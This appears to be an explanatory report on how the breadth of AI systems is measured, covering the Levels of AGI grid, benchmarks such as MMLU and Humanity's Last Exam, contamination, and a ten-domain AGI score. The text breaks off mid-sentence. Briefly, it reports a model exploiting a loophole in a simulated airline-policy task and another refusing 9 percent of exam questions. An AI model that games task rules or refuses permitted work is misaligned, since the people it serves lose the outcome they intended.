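# How much of human cognition current AI systems match, and how that breadth is measured

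## What breadth means and the terms needed to measure it

The breadth of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, also called its generality, is the range of different abilities or tasks it handles. Its performance level is how well it does on any one of them, which researchers usually measure against a group of people. Most adults can reason, remember, learn, see, plan and deal with others, though how well they do so varies. Measuring how much of human cognition a system matches means finding out which human abilities it has and how well it performs each one.

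A system can be very strong but very narrow. A pocket calculator, for example, beats every living person at long division but can do almost nothing else. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), contrasts it with the first large language models, programs that learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They were barely articulate, yet general, because a user could ask them for nearly anything. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as narrow and strong, a bad chess program as narrow and weak, and OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 as perhaps general and weak.

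Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that is both general and strong, with human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ so much that OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close is true under some and false under others.

### The Levels of AGI grid

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) presents the two quantities as a grid, with six rows for performance and two columns for breadth. From Level 2 up, the thresholds are based on adults who have the skill in question, so a system's French is compared with that of French speakers, not of everyone. The examples in the grid reflect AI systems as of 2023.

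| Level | Threshold | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people working through a computer platform |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; the best language models on a few tasks | none |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
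| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | none |

"Levels of AGI" puts calculator software at its lowest level because it does not count it as AI. AlphaFold is at the highest level because it predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins better than leading scientists can. The best language models at the time appear twice, as Emerging general systems and as Competent narrow systems for tasks such as writing short essays and simple code. Researchers call such uneven performance across tasks a jagged profile.

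Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100 percent, since individual people also have uneven abilities and are still generally intelligent. They proposed that a claim could be refuted by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. The grid therefore provides terms for describing systems more than a way to measure them. As Todd notes, a 2025 revision still placed the best systems no higher than Emerging. Without an agreed list of tasks, it is hard to see what result would have required a higher rating.

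Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the proposal came from their objection that the two-column grid treats generality as a yes-or-no property. They are right about breadth, because a system that goes from a third of human abilities to two thirds has changed a great deal but may stay in the same column.

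### Language models, reasoning models and agents

Most AI systems that researchers now compare with people have a language model at their core. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes how developers build these models. They start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the output is wrong. Post-training then adapts the model for use. It includes reinforcement learning, in which outputs that people prefer or a program can verify receive a reward signal that makes similar outputs more likely.

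It is not obvious why a next-word predictor should be general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, argues that the task is special because doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He also thinks that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated inside these models. In people they can be separated, since someone who loses the use of words through brain damage can still play chess or compose music.

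A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered that it was a sugar cube, explaining that sugar looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against the clues and chose the coffee bean. Writing the extra steps takes more computing power each time someone uses the model.

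An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a memory store, plus software that lets it plan, act, look at the result and act again with little human supervision.

### Benchmarks, baselines and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric counts answers that match the key exactly.

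Construct validity is the degree to which such a score is evidence about the phenomenon. It can fail without being noticed, as Bean and colleagues illustrate with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score will not predict how well it handles large numbers. Contamination also undermines validity, because if the questions or close copies of them were in the model's training data, a high score may reflect memory alone.

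A task battery is a set of tests, each aimed at a different ability. Ten short tests of different abilities measure each one less precisely than a thousand questions on contract law would measure knowledge of that subject, but they can reveal gaps in abilities that the law questions don't test.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, say those people should have the same instructions, response format and tools as the machine. Benchmarks often fall short of this standard, and claims of "human-level" performance often have no measured human performance behind them. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 32.4 percent included a comparison with people. *HumanVQA* (2026) found a higher rate among benchmarks for models that handle images and text, where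 49 of 101 reported a baseline. Only one of them gave a time limit for the human participants, and only one gave the resolution of their screens.

The harness is the software around a model in a test, and it determines what the model sees, remembers and can do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades the results, from the agent harness, which lets the model call tools and act. Testing an agent means testing the model and its agent harness together. Burnell and colleagues accept this and recommend evaluating the whole system. They concede that, awkwardly, a model's measured intelligence then rises when engineers improve the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A system can also perform worse in use than it is able to. Morris and colleagues thought that DALL-E 2 was Expert-level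 in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best pictures.

An agent's score also depends on how many attempts it gets and whether all of them must succeed or only one. If an agent succeeds on 75 percent of its tries at a task, the chance that three tries all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42 percent, while the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. Reporting only one of these figures can make the same agent look unreliable or nearly perfect. Anthropic recommends measuring whether every try succeeds for products whose customers expect the same good result each time, and whether at least one does where a single success is enough.

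Unlike the terms so far, which concern what a system can do, alignment concerns what it tends to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behavior, goals and values. A test result can reflect both ability and alignment. Anthropic reports that in a simulated flight-booking task, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and produced a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had planned for. The grader recorded this as a failure. The model did not lack ability, but the airline may or may not have wanted that solution.

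### Why a short test works for people

Psychologists do not have to test every human ability separately, which would take a very long time. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's results in several school subjects and found that every pair correlated positively, meaning that a child who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of results do not rise and fall together, and 1 means that they do so perfectly. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, classics and mathematics at 0.70, and mathematics and music at 0.51.

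Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains many correlations like these by a few underlying variables. In the simplest case there is just one, which Spearman called g, for general intelligence. Each subject has a loading, which is its correlation with g, and the model predicts that any two subjects correlate at the product of their loadings:

r(1,2) = λ₁ × λ₂

The loadings in Spearman's data were 0.958 for classics, 0.882 for French, 0.750 for mathematics and 0.646 for music. Multiplying the loadings in pairs gives 0.84 for classics and French, 0.72 for classics and mathematics, and 0.48 for mathematics and music. Each product is within 0.03 of the observed correlation.

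In practice, the correlation lets us predict a child's score in one subject from their score in another. If a child is one standard deviation above average in classics, the best linear guess is that the same child is 0.70 standard deviations above average in mathematics. The guess is imprecise for any one child, since about half the variation in mathematics (1 − 0.70²) is unrelated to classics. A few more tests make it more precise, which is why an hour or two of testing can reveal so much about a person.

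The pattern has held up across many test batteries and populations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says that a single component captures 40 to 60 percent of the variation. Later psychologists placed broad abilities, such as reasoning and acquired knowledge, between g and the individual skills. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory describes this arrangement in detail. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real mental capacity or only a summary of many small processes that different tests share. Either way, a child's performance in classics can be used to guess their performance in mathematics, provided that the child resembles the children in the data.

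### When the test-taker is not a person

In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common part of IQ tests, the taker picks the shape that completes a pattern. People who do well tend to have high fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that this correlation holds only for the population in the original research, which was human, so it does not extend to machines. AI systems had by then done well on IQ tests for decades, but most experts still denied that they had human-level intelligence.

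Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The device may well display a number, and if the number is zero, no one declares the robot dead. What they require before anyone compares people and models on a human test is measurement invariance, which has an exact form. Write the score on item i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the hidden trait, λᵢ the item's loading, αᵢ a constant and εᵢ noise. The test is invariant if takers with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. If the loadings differ between people and models, equal totals do not indicate equal traits. Personality questionnaires offer a plain case. Some of their items run in reverse, so a model that picks the same option every time can come out with a score near the human average.

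Comparing models with one another does not restore the human pattern either, because models are less independent of each other than the people in a psychologist's sample. As Krakauer observes, developers build each model to improve on the last. They also train models on overlapping text and tune them against well-known benchmarks. Any of these practices could make scores rise together even if no shared ability underlies them.

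The objection rules out inferring a human-like trait from a test score, but it doesn't change the fact that the system solved the problems on the test. Human results also carry some information about machines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people's errors and models' errors correlate, provided that researchers have a good measure of difficulty. But each of a machine's abilities needs its own test, because one can't be safely inferred from another, as it often can in people. Someone who hears that a person has passed the bar exam can safely assume that this person can count the chairs in a photograph. The leading AI systems of 2025 answered expert-level science questions but still struggled to count objects in an image, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

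### Human-level compared with whom

Once the tests exist, evaluators have to choose which people to compare the system with, and that choice affects whether it counts as human-level. Suppose that on a chemistry test the median adult scores 30 percent, a well-educated adult 50 and a typical chemist 70, and that the best answer from a panel of chemists is right 90 percent of the time. A system that scores 60 percent is far above the median adult, slightly above the well-educated adult, below the typical chemist and far below the panel.

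Each of these choices has its defenders. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high school degree. They want a wide range of people who have the knowledge that real tasks require and that people typically acquire in school. A 2025 definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Krakauer discusses, uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Todd finds it uninteresting for AI to outperform randomly selected people, because employers hire specialists for most jobs.

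Todd's argument is sound for a single job, but across many tasks the skilled comparison group keeps changing. To be Competent across most tasks, a system must match the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounting and the median programmer at coding, which no individual human does. A system could therefore surpass every person in breadth and still fall short of the Competent row. This is a reason to keep the ordinary adult as one comparison, even where comparing with experts is more useful.

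Pooling experts raises the human baseline further. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience in the area of their task and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours on the relevant literature first. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. There may be no participant who reached the baseline on more than one task.

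Romero and colleagues object to using graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers as human subjects, as researchers often do, and would replace them with the whole world population. On their scale, a task has difficulty L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of all people who would succeed at it and B is a base that they fit to the data for each ability. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. Nobody has tested a sample of all humanity, so they have a language model estimate p from the results and demographics of the people who took the test. The scale makes different abilities comparable, but its human baseline is partly a model's estimate.

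## Exams across many subjects: from MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers first measured the breadth of large language models by giving them exams in many subjects. The best known is MMLU, named after the 2020 paper *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It covers 57 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit that includes MMLU, describes it as having about 14,000 four-choice test questions, at a level between high school and professional exams.

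### MMLU and saturation

Hendrycks and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 by naming the subject, showing it a few solved questions and then asking a new one. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9 and 26.0 percent, about what random guessing would give. The largest scored 43.9 percent, and luck accounts for part of that score too. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among four choices, its expected score is

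s = k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 43.9 percent therefore corresponds to knowing about 25 percent of the answers.

Hendrycks and colleagues also reported that crowd workers without special training got 34.5 percent, and estimated that experts, each answering in their own field, would get about 90 percent. A model had therefore already outscored the crowd workers in 2020, when hardly anyone thought AI matched human cognition.

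*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the leading models scored above 90 percent on MMLU by early 2025. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A difference of two points may then come from a handful of badly written questions. Models have since saturated harder exams too. For this reason, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, dropped the graduate-level science exam GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists that exam as a legacy test, along with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

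### How Humanity's Last Exam was made

Phan and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, intended Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to be the last exam of this kind that anyone would need. Its questions are closed-ended, meaning that each has a known answer a program can check responses against. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, attracted by $500,000 in prizes and the offer of co-authorship.

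Several leading models tried each question submitted to Humanity's Last Exam before any human reviewer saw it. An exact-answer question went forward only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse, on average, than random guessing. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the writers improve them, and organizers and expert reviewers made the final selection. The public exam has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. About 14 percent require looking at an image, and 24 percent are multiple choice.

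Humanity's Last Exam includes a question about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another about which syllables in a Hebrew verse from the Psalms end in a consonant, according to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronunciation. The specialist who wrote one of these questions would probably get the other wrong. Phan and colleagues report no human score alongside the models' scores, and doing well on the whole exam would take knowledge closer to that of a university's entire faculty than to that of any one member.

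When Humanity's Last Exam launched, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent, and the best model, o3-mini, scored 13.4 percent on the questions without images. The models were also overconfident. When Phan and colleagues asked each one how sure it was of its answers, the typical gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was over 70 percentage points. They acknowledge that the scores were low partly because they had removed questions that models could answer. A launch score of 3 percent is therefore weak evidence of how far models were from experts on academic questions in general.

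### Scores in 2026

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with web search and the ability to run code, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for the model. In August 2026, Claude Mythos 5 ranked first with 59 percent on AnotherWrapper's *Humanity's Last Exam (No Tools)*, a leaderboard on a price-comparison site.

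In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the organizations behind the original. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 68 percent.

| Model | Exam | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HLE, at launch | 2.7% |
| o3-mini | HLE, at launch, text questions only | 13.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | HLE, no tools | 56.8% |
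| Claude Mythos Preview | HLE, with tools | 64.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | HLE, no tools | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HLE-Diamond | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HLE-Diamond | 68% |

By mid-November, two newer models led HLE-Diamond, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Half the questions in HLE-Diamond test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 percent on the reasoning half, but only 58 and 50 percent on the knowledge half. Many of their errors are therefore about obscure facts, like the one about hummingbirds, that most educated adults don't know either.

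A model can also lose points by declining to answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9 percent of HLE questions and still scored 53 percent, a record at the time.

### Errors in the answer key

Nobody knows what score a perfect student would get on HLE, because some of its official answers are wrong. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, concluded in 2025 that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

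The filter probably made this worse by raising the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong official answer, and models can solve 80 percent of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190, but it removes almost none of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers those correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent. Human reviewers must then find them among questions chosen for being hard.

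Scale AI paid the public to report mistakes and removed the confirmed ones before finalizing the exam at 2,500 questions in April 2025, but many mistakes remained. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a check of every question by experts and models. The first stage confirmed only 668 questions as correct. The rest needed repair or further study, though not all were wrong. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been faulty. Scores on the original exam therefore understate what models can do.

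### Contamination

Contamination pushes scores the other way. It usually happens in steps:

1. Researchers publish a test so that others can use it.
2. People copy the questions and answers into papers, code repositories and forums.
3. A developer collects text from the web to train a model and picks up some of these copies.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict that text, including the answer that follows each question. The more copies there are, the stronger the effect.
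5. When an evaluator later asks the question, its wording is enough to bring back the answer, whether or not the model could have worked it out.

Even without exact copies of the questions, a model may gain from paraphrases or from heavy practice on questions in the same style. A model with web search can also look up answers during the test. For the run with tools, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE and had another model read the transcripts. Answers retrieved from such sites counted as wrong.

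Outsiders can rarely search a developer's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in the scores. One method is to keep some questions private and compare scores on the two sets. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of the same difficulty, it has probably seen the public ones or something close to them. Scale Labs keeps a held-out set of HLE questions for this comparison. Artificial Analysis now bases 60 percent of its index on tests whose questions or answers are not public.

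The other method is to write a fresh parallel test, with new questions that match the old ones in form and difficulty. The gap between the two scores then estimates the effect, but it has to be large enough to rule out chance. If a model gets about 80 percent on two tests of 1,000 questions each, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

so a gap of less than about 3.5 points could easily be luck.

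Hugh Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write roughly 1,200 new word problems in the style of GSM8K, matching the originals in the number of steps and in how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word tended to have larger gaps, as one would expect if memorization was part of the cause. Even the models with the largest gaps could solve many problems they had never seen, so contamination had inflated their scores but did not account for most of them.

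This result concerns school arithmetic, where a method learned on one problem works on the next. Memorizing answers could matter far more on an exam about rare facts, because one fact can't be worked out from another.

Writing parallel tests by hand is slow, so some researchers generate variants with a program, which brings back the problem of wrong answers. *VeRA* (2026) describes one safeguard. A judge model sees a new question five times in random order, twice with the program's answer and three times with an altered one, and has to tell which is which. In a trial on 50 items, requiring four correct judgments out of five let through one bad question and rejected three good ones. Requiring all five let through no bad questions but rejected 14 good ones.

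### Research problems

Exams now also include research-level problems. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The tier was saturated less than a year later, with Claude Fable 5 reaching 88 percent on its second version and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reporting 98 percent for the model of that name.

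*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 theoretical physics calculations from unpublished research, so the model could not have read the answers. Most of the calculations would take a leading expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. Graders at first marked several of these answers wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes.

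The same model scored 72 percent on another set of research-level physics questions, the hard part of CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis made that set by starting with 70 questions and removing the 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. The two scores are compatible because a percentage depends heavily on the choice of questions, and neither score measures the share of physics that the model can do.

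Open problems have no answer key at all, and in autumn 2026 AI systems solved several famous ones:

- **The Unique Games Conjecture.** OpenAI released an AI proof on October 6, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). For many optimization problems, the result implies that even a slight improvement on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.
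- **The Riemann hypothesis.** This conjecture from 1859 concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematics done with AI proved it in November.
- **The invariant subspace problem.** It asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. An Anthropic model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that doesn't, as *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes.
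- **The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.** An OpenAI model disproved it by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, according to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026).

The first, third and fourth of these also have formal versions that a computer program has checked step by step. In physics, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems about black holes during testing.

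### From exam score to ability

A broad exam is good evidence about knowledge because thousands of questions from a hundred subjects are a large sample of what universities teach. Neither contamination of the size Zhang and colleagues found nor the errors in HLE would overturn the finding that leading models know more academic material than any one person.

A high score on MMLU or Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is much weaker evidence of other cognitive abilities than of the ability to answer exam questions. Each question stands alone, so a model can forget everything between questions without losing points. Neither exam requires moving an object or keeping a project going for a month, and most questions don't require vision. These abilities need separate tests. In the paper introducing HLE, Phan and colleagues write that a high score would not by itself indicate AGI or the ability to do research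 independently.

Exams also tend to reward guessing. When only correct answers count, a confident mistake scores the same as "I don't know", even though the difference matters to someone relying on the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but its hallucination rate, or how often it guesses when it does not know the answer, is 59 percent.

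Easy questions can reveal gaps in a model's abilities that hard ones do not. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts for tasks that people find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers from the 18 models tested.

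The proofs are the best evidence that high scores reflect more than memory, because a model cannot recall a proof that nobody has written. It might have assembled one from familiar pieces, as human mathematicians often do, but that would still be reasoning. The Unique Games Conjecture result seems to go further. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the problem, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

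That settles the question of recall for mathematics, and some people use such results to argue that AGI exists. The proofs can't establish this alone, because they test none of the abilities that the exams leave out. Even among text-only abilities, the best model at one isn't necessarily the best at another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the corresponding software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

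## The ten-domain AGI score based on human intelligence tests

Exams test what people have learned but leave out most of the abilities they use to learn, which psychologists have long tested separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts those psychological tests for machines and combines the results into an AGI score from 0 to 100 percent. Dan Hendrycks had also led the work on MMLU. His 32 co-authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the underlying theory, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about language models.

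"A Definition of AGI" defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both versatility (breadth) and proficiency (performance level). A system that scores 100 percent has reached AGI in this sense.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, from crystallized intelligence, a person's acquired knowledge and skill. He proposed that people use fluid intelligence to build crystallized intelligence, so a child who reasons well will tend to learn more from the same lessons. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) summarize the evidence that fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life, while crystallized knowledge peaks later and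 stays fairly stable for longer.

Horn added further abilities, and in 1993 Carroll published a large survey of factor-analytic studies. The resulting theory has three layers, which Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, describes from the bottom up:

1. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as discovering a rule from examples or remembering which items go together.
2. About 16 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each covering several narrow ones.
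3. The general factor g, which is related to all the broad abilities but more closely to some than to others. Fluid reasoning usually has a high loading on g, and processing speed a lower one.

The middle layer of broad abilities explains correlations between tests that g alone does not. If g were the only shared factor, the correlation between any two tests would equal the product of their loadings on g, as was nearly true of Spearman's school subjects. But two tests of similar abilities, such as rotating a shape in the mind and folding one, typically correlate more strongly than that.

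Since the late 1990s, publishers have revised almost all the major clinical intelligence tests along the lines of CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the best-validated model of human cognition, but also cite psychologists who dispute parts of it.

### Ten domains and two models

Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and made each worth 10 points. They then scored OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025.

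| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Does making a sandwich take longer than baking bread? | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | How many times does the letter r appear in "raspberry"? | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | A square with sides of 3 and an equilateral triangle have equal perimeters. How long is each side of the triangle? | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Mary takes a can of chips to the cashier. The chips inside are moldy. Is she likely to know? | 0 | 7 |
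| Working memory | Add 40 to the end of the list 10, 20, 30, then reverse it. | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Name as many round objects as possible in a minute. | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path to the center of a maze. | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Do the nonsense words "tref" and "gref" rhyme? | 0 | 6 |
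| Speed | Decide as quickly as possible whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger. | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Storage is learning something new and keeping it, while retrieval is recalling what one already knows, quickly and without making things up. GPT-5 earned all 4 of its retrieval points for listing words and ideas fluently. It earned none for accuracy because it often invented facts. One test question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place.

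GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from images and sound, where GPT-4 scored zero, and another 13 from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning.

The score leaves out motor skill and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. A system may, for example, use a virtual mouse where a person would use a hand. The score also leaves out specialized know-how that people are paid for. Hendrycks and colleagues say their subject is human-level AI, not AI that could do the work of a whole economy, and they reject profit as a measure of generality because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. Social skill has no domain of its own, but parts of it appear in several. Recognizing a facial expression counts as vision, and working out what another person knows counts as reasoning.

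### How a system earns its points

The definition is a written specification that people apply by hand, with no fixed set of questions and no program to compute the score. An evaluator reads what each task requires, runs the best tests available at the time, and judges whether the system can do the task. Hendrycks and colleagues name existing benchmarks for many tasks, but they usually treat a good score on one as necessary but not sufficient to show that the system can do the task. They also tell evaluators to reword questions in case the system has seen them before. Testing this way makes the test harder to train for than a public exam, but two careful evaluators can arrive at different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

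Most of the points depend on passing a threshold, so the score can hide progress. To earn the 2 points for visual reasoning, a system must score above 80 percent on each of five benchmarks. One of these is SPACE, a test of spatial skills such as mental rotation. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott (2025) report results on part of SPACE in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent, GPT-5 scored 70.8 and the average person scored 88.9. GPT-5 had closed more than half of GPT-4o's gap to the average person but still earned 0 points for visual reasoning.

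Thresholds also make some scores hard to interpret. In visual perception, a system gets 2 points for mastering any one of five tasks and 4 points only for mastering all five. GPT-5 got 2, so it could have mastered anywhere from one to four tasks.

Some of the thresholds are higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks on the Raven's Progressive Matrices puzzles require a score at or above the 90th percentile, and full marks in algebra and geometry require solving problems from school mathematics competitions. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 percent describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a college degree. They don't report any person's total score, so it is unclear how far above 57 a typical graduate would score.

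### Working around a missing ability

GPT-5's zero for storage may surprise people who have used a chatbot that seems to remember them. The tests for this domain start a new session, so the original material is no longer in the model's context, and they forbid tools such as web search. Khoja and Hiscott explain that developers freeze a model's connections after training, so using the model doesn't change them.

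Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for using a strength to make up for a missing ability. They describe two main cases.

The first uses working memory in place of long-term storage. A model can process a large amount of text at once, up to a limit called its context window. If the software around the model puts old conversations or a company's entire codebase into that window, the model can answer questions about them as if it remembered them. But it has to process the material again each time, which takes computing power, and very long text can overload its attention. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this approach fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that a real solution might be to add a module whose connections keep changing as the system learns.

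In the second case, search substitutes for accurate recall. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. This reduces invented facts, but it also hides that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training. Looking up documents also doesn't give the model a growing memory of its experiences with a particular user or project.

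Reynolds suggests removing the aid and testing again. If a model can recall a user's preferences only while they are in its context window, it has not learned them. People also rely on notes and search engines, but a person who loses a notebook still remembers much of what was in it.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a score on this scale for any model released in 2026. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and Jolakoski and colleagues still used the 2025 scores that autumn. The 57 percent total is therefore a result for one model from August 2025, not an estimate for today's systems.

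GPT-5 already scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics, so the proofs of famous conjectures in autumn 2026 would not raise the AGI score. Any increase has to come from the other domains, and a system that still scored zero for memory storage could reach at most 90 percent.

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on their article, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast, but he gave no new scores.

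### What a single zero does to the average

GPT-5's results, as percentages of the points available in each domain, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is

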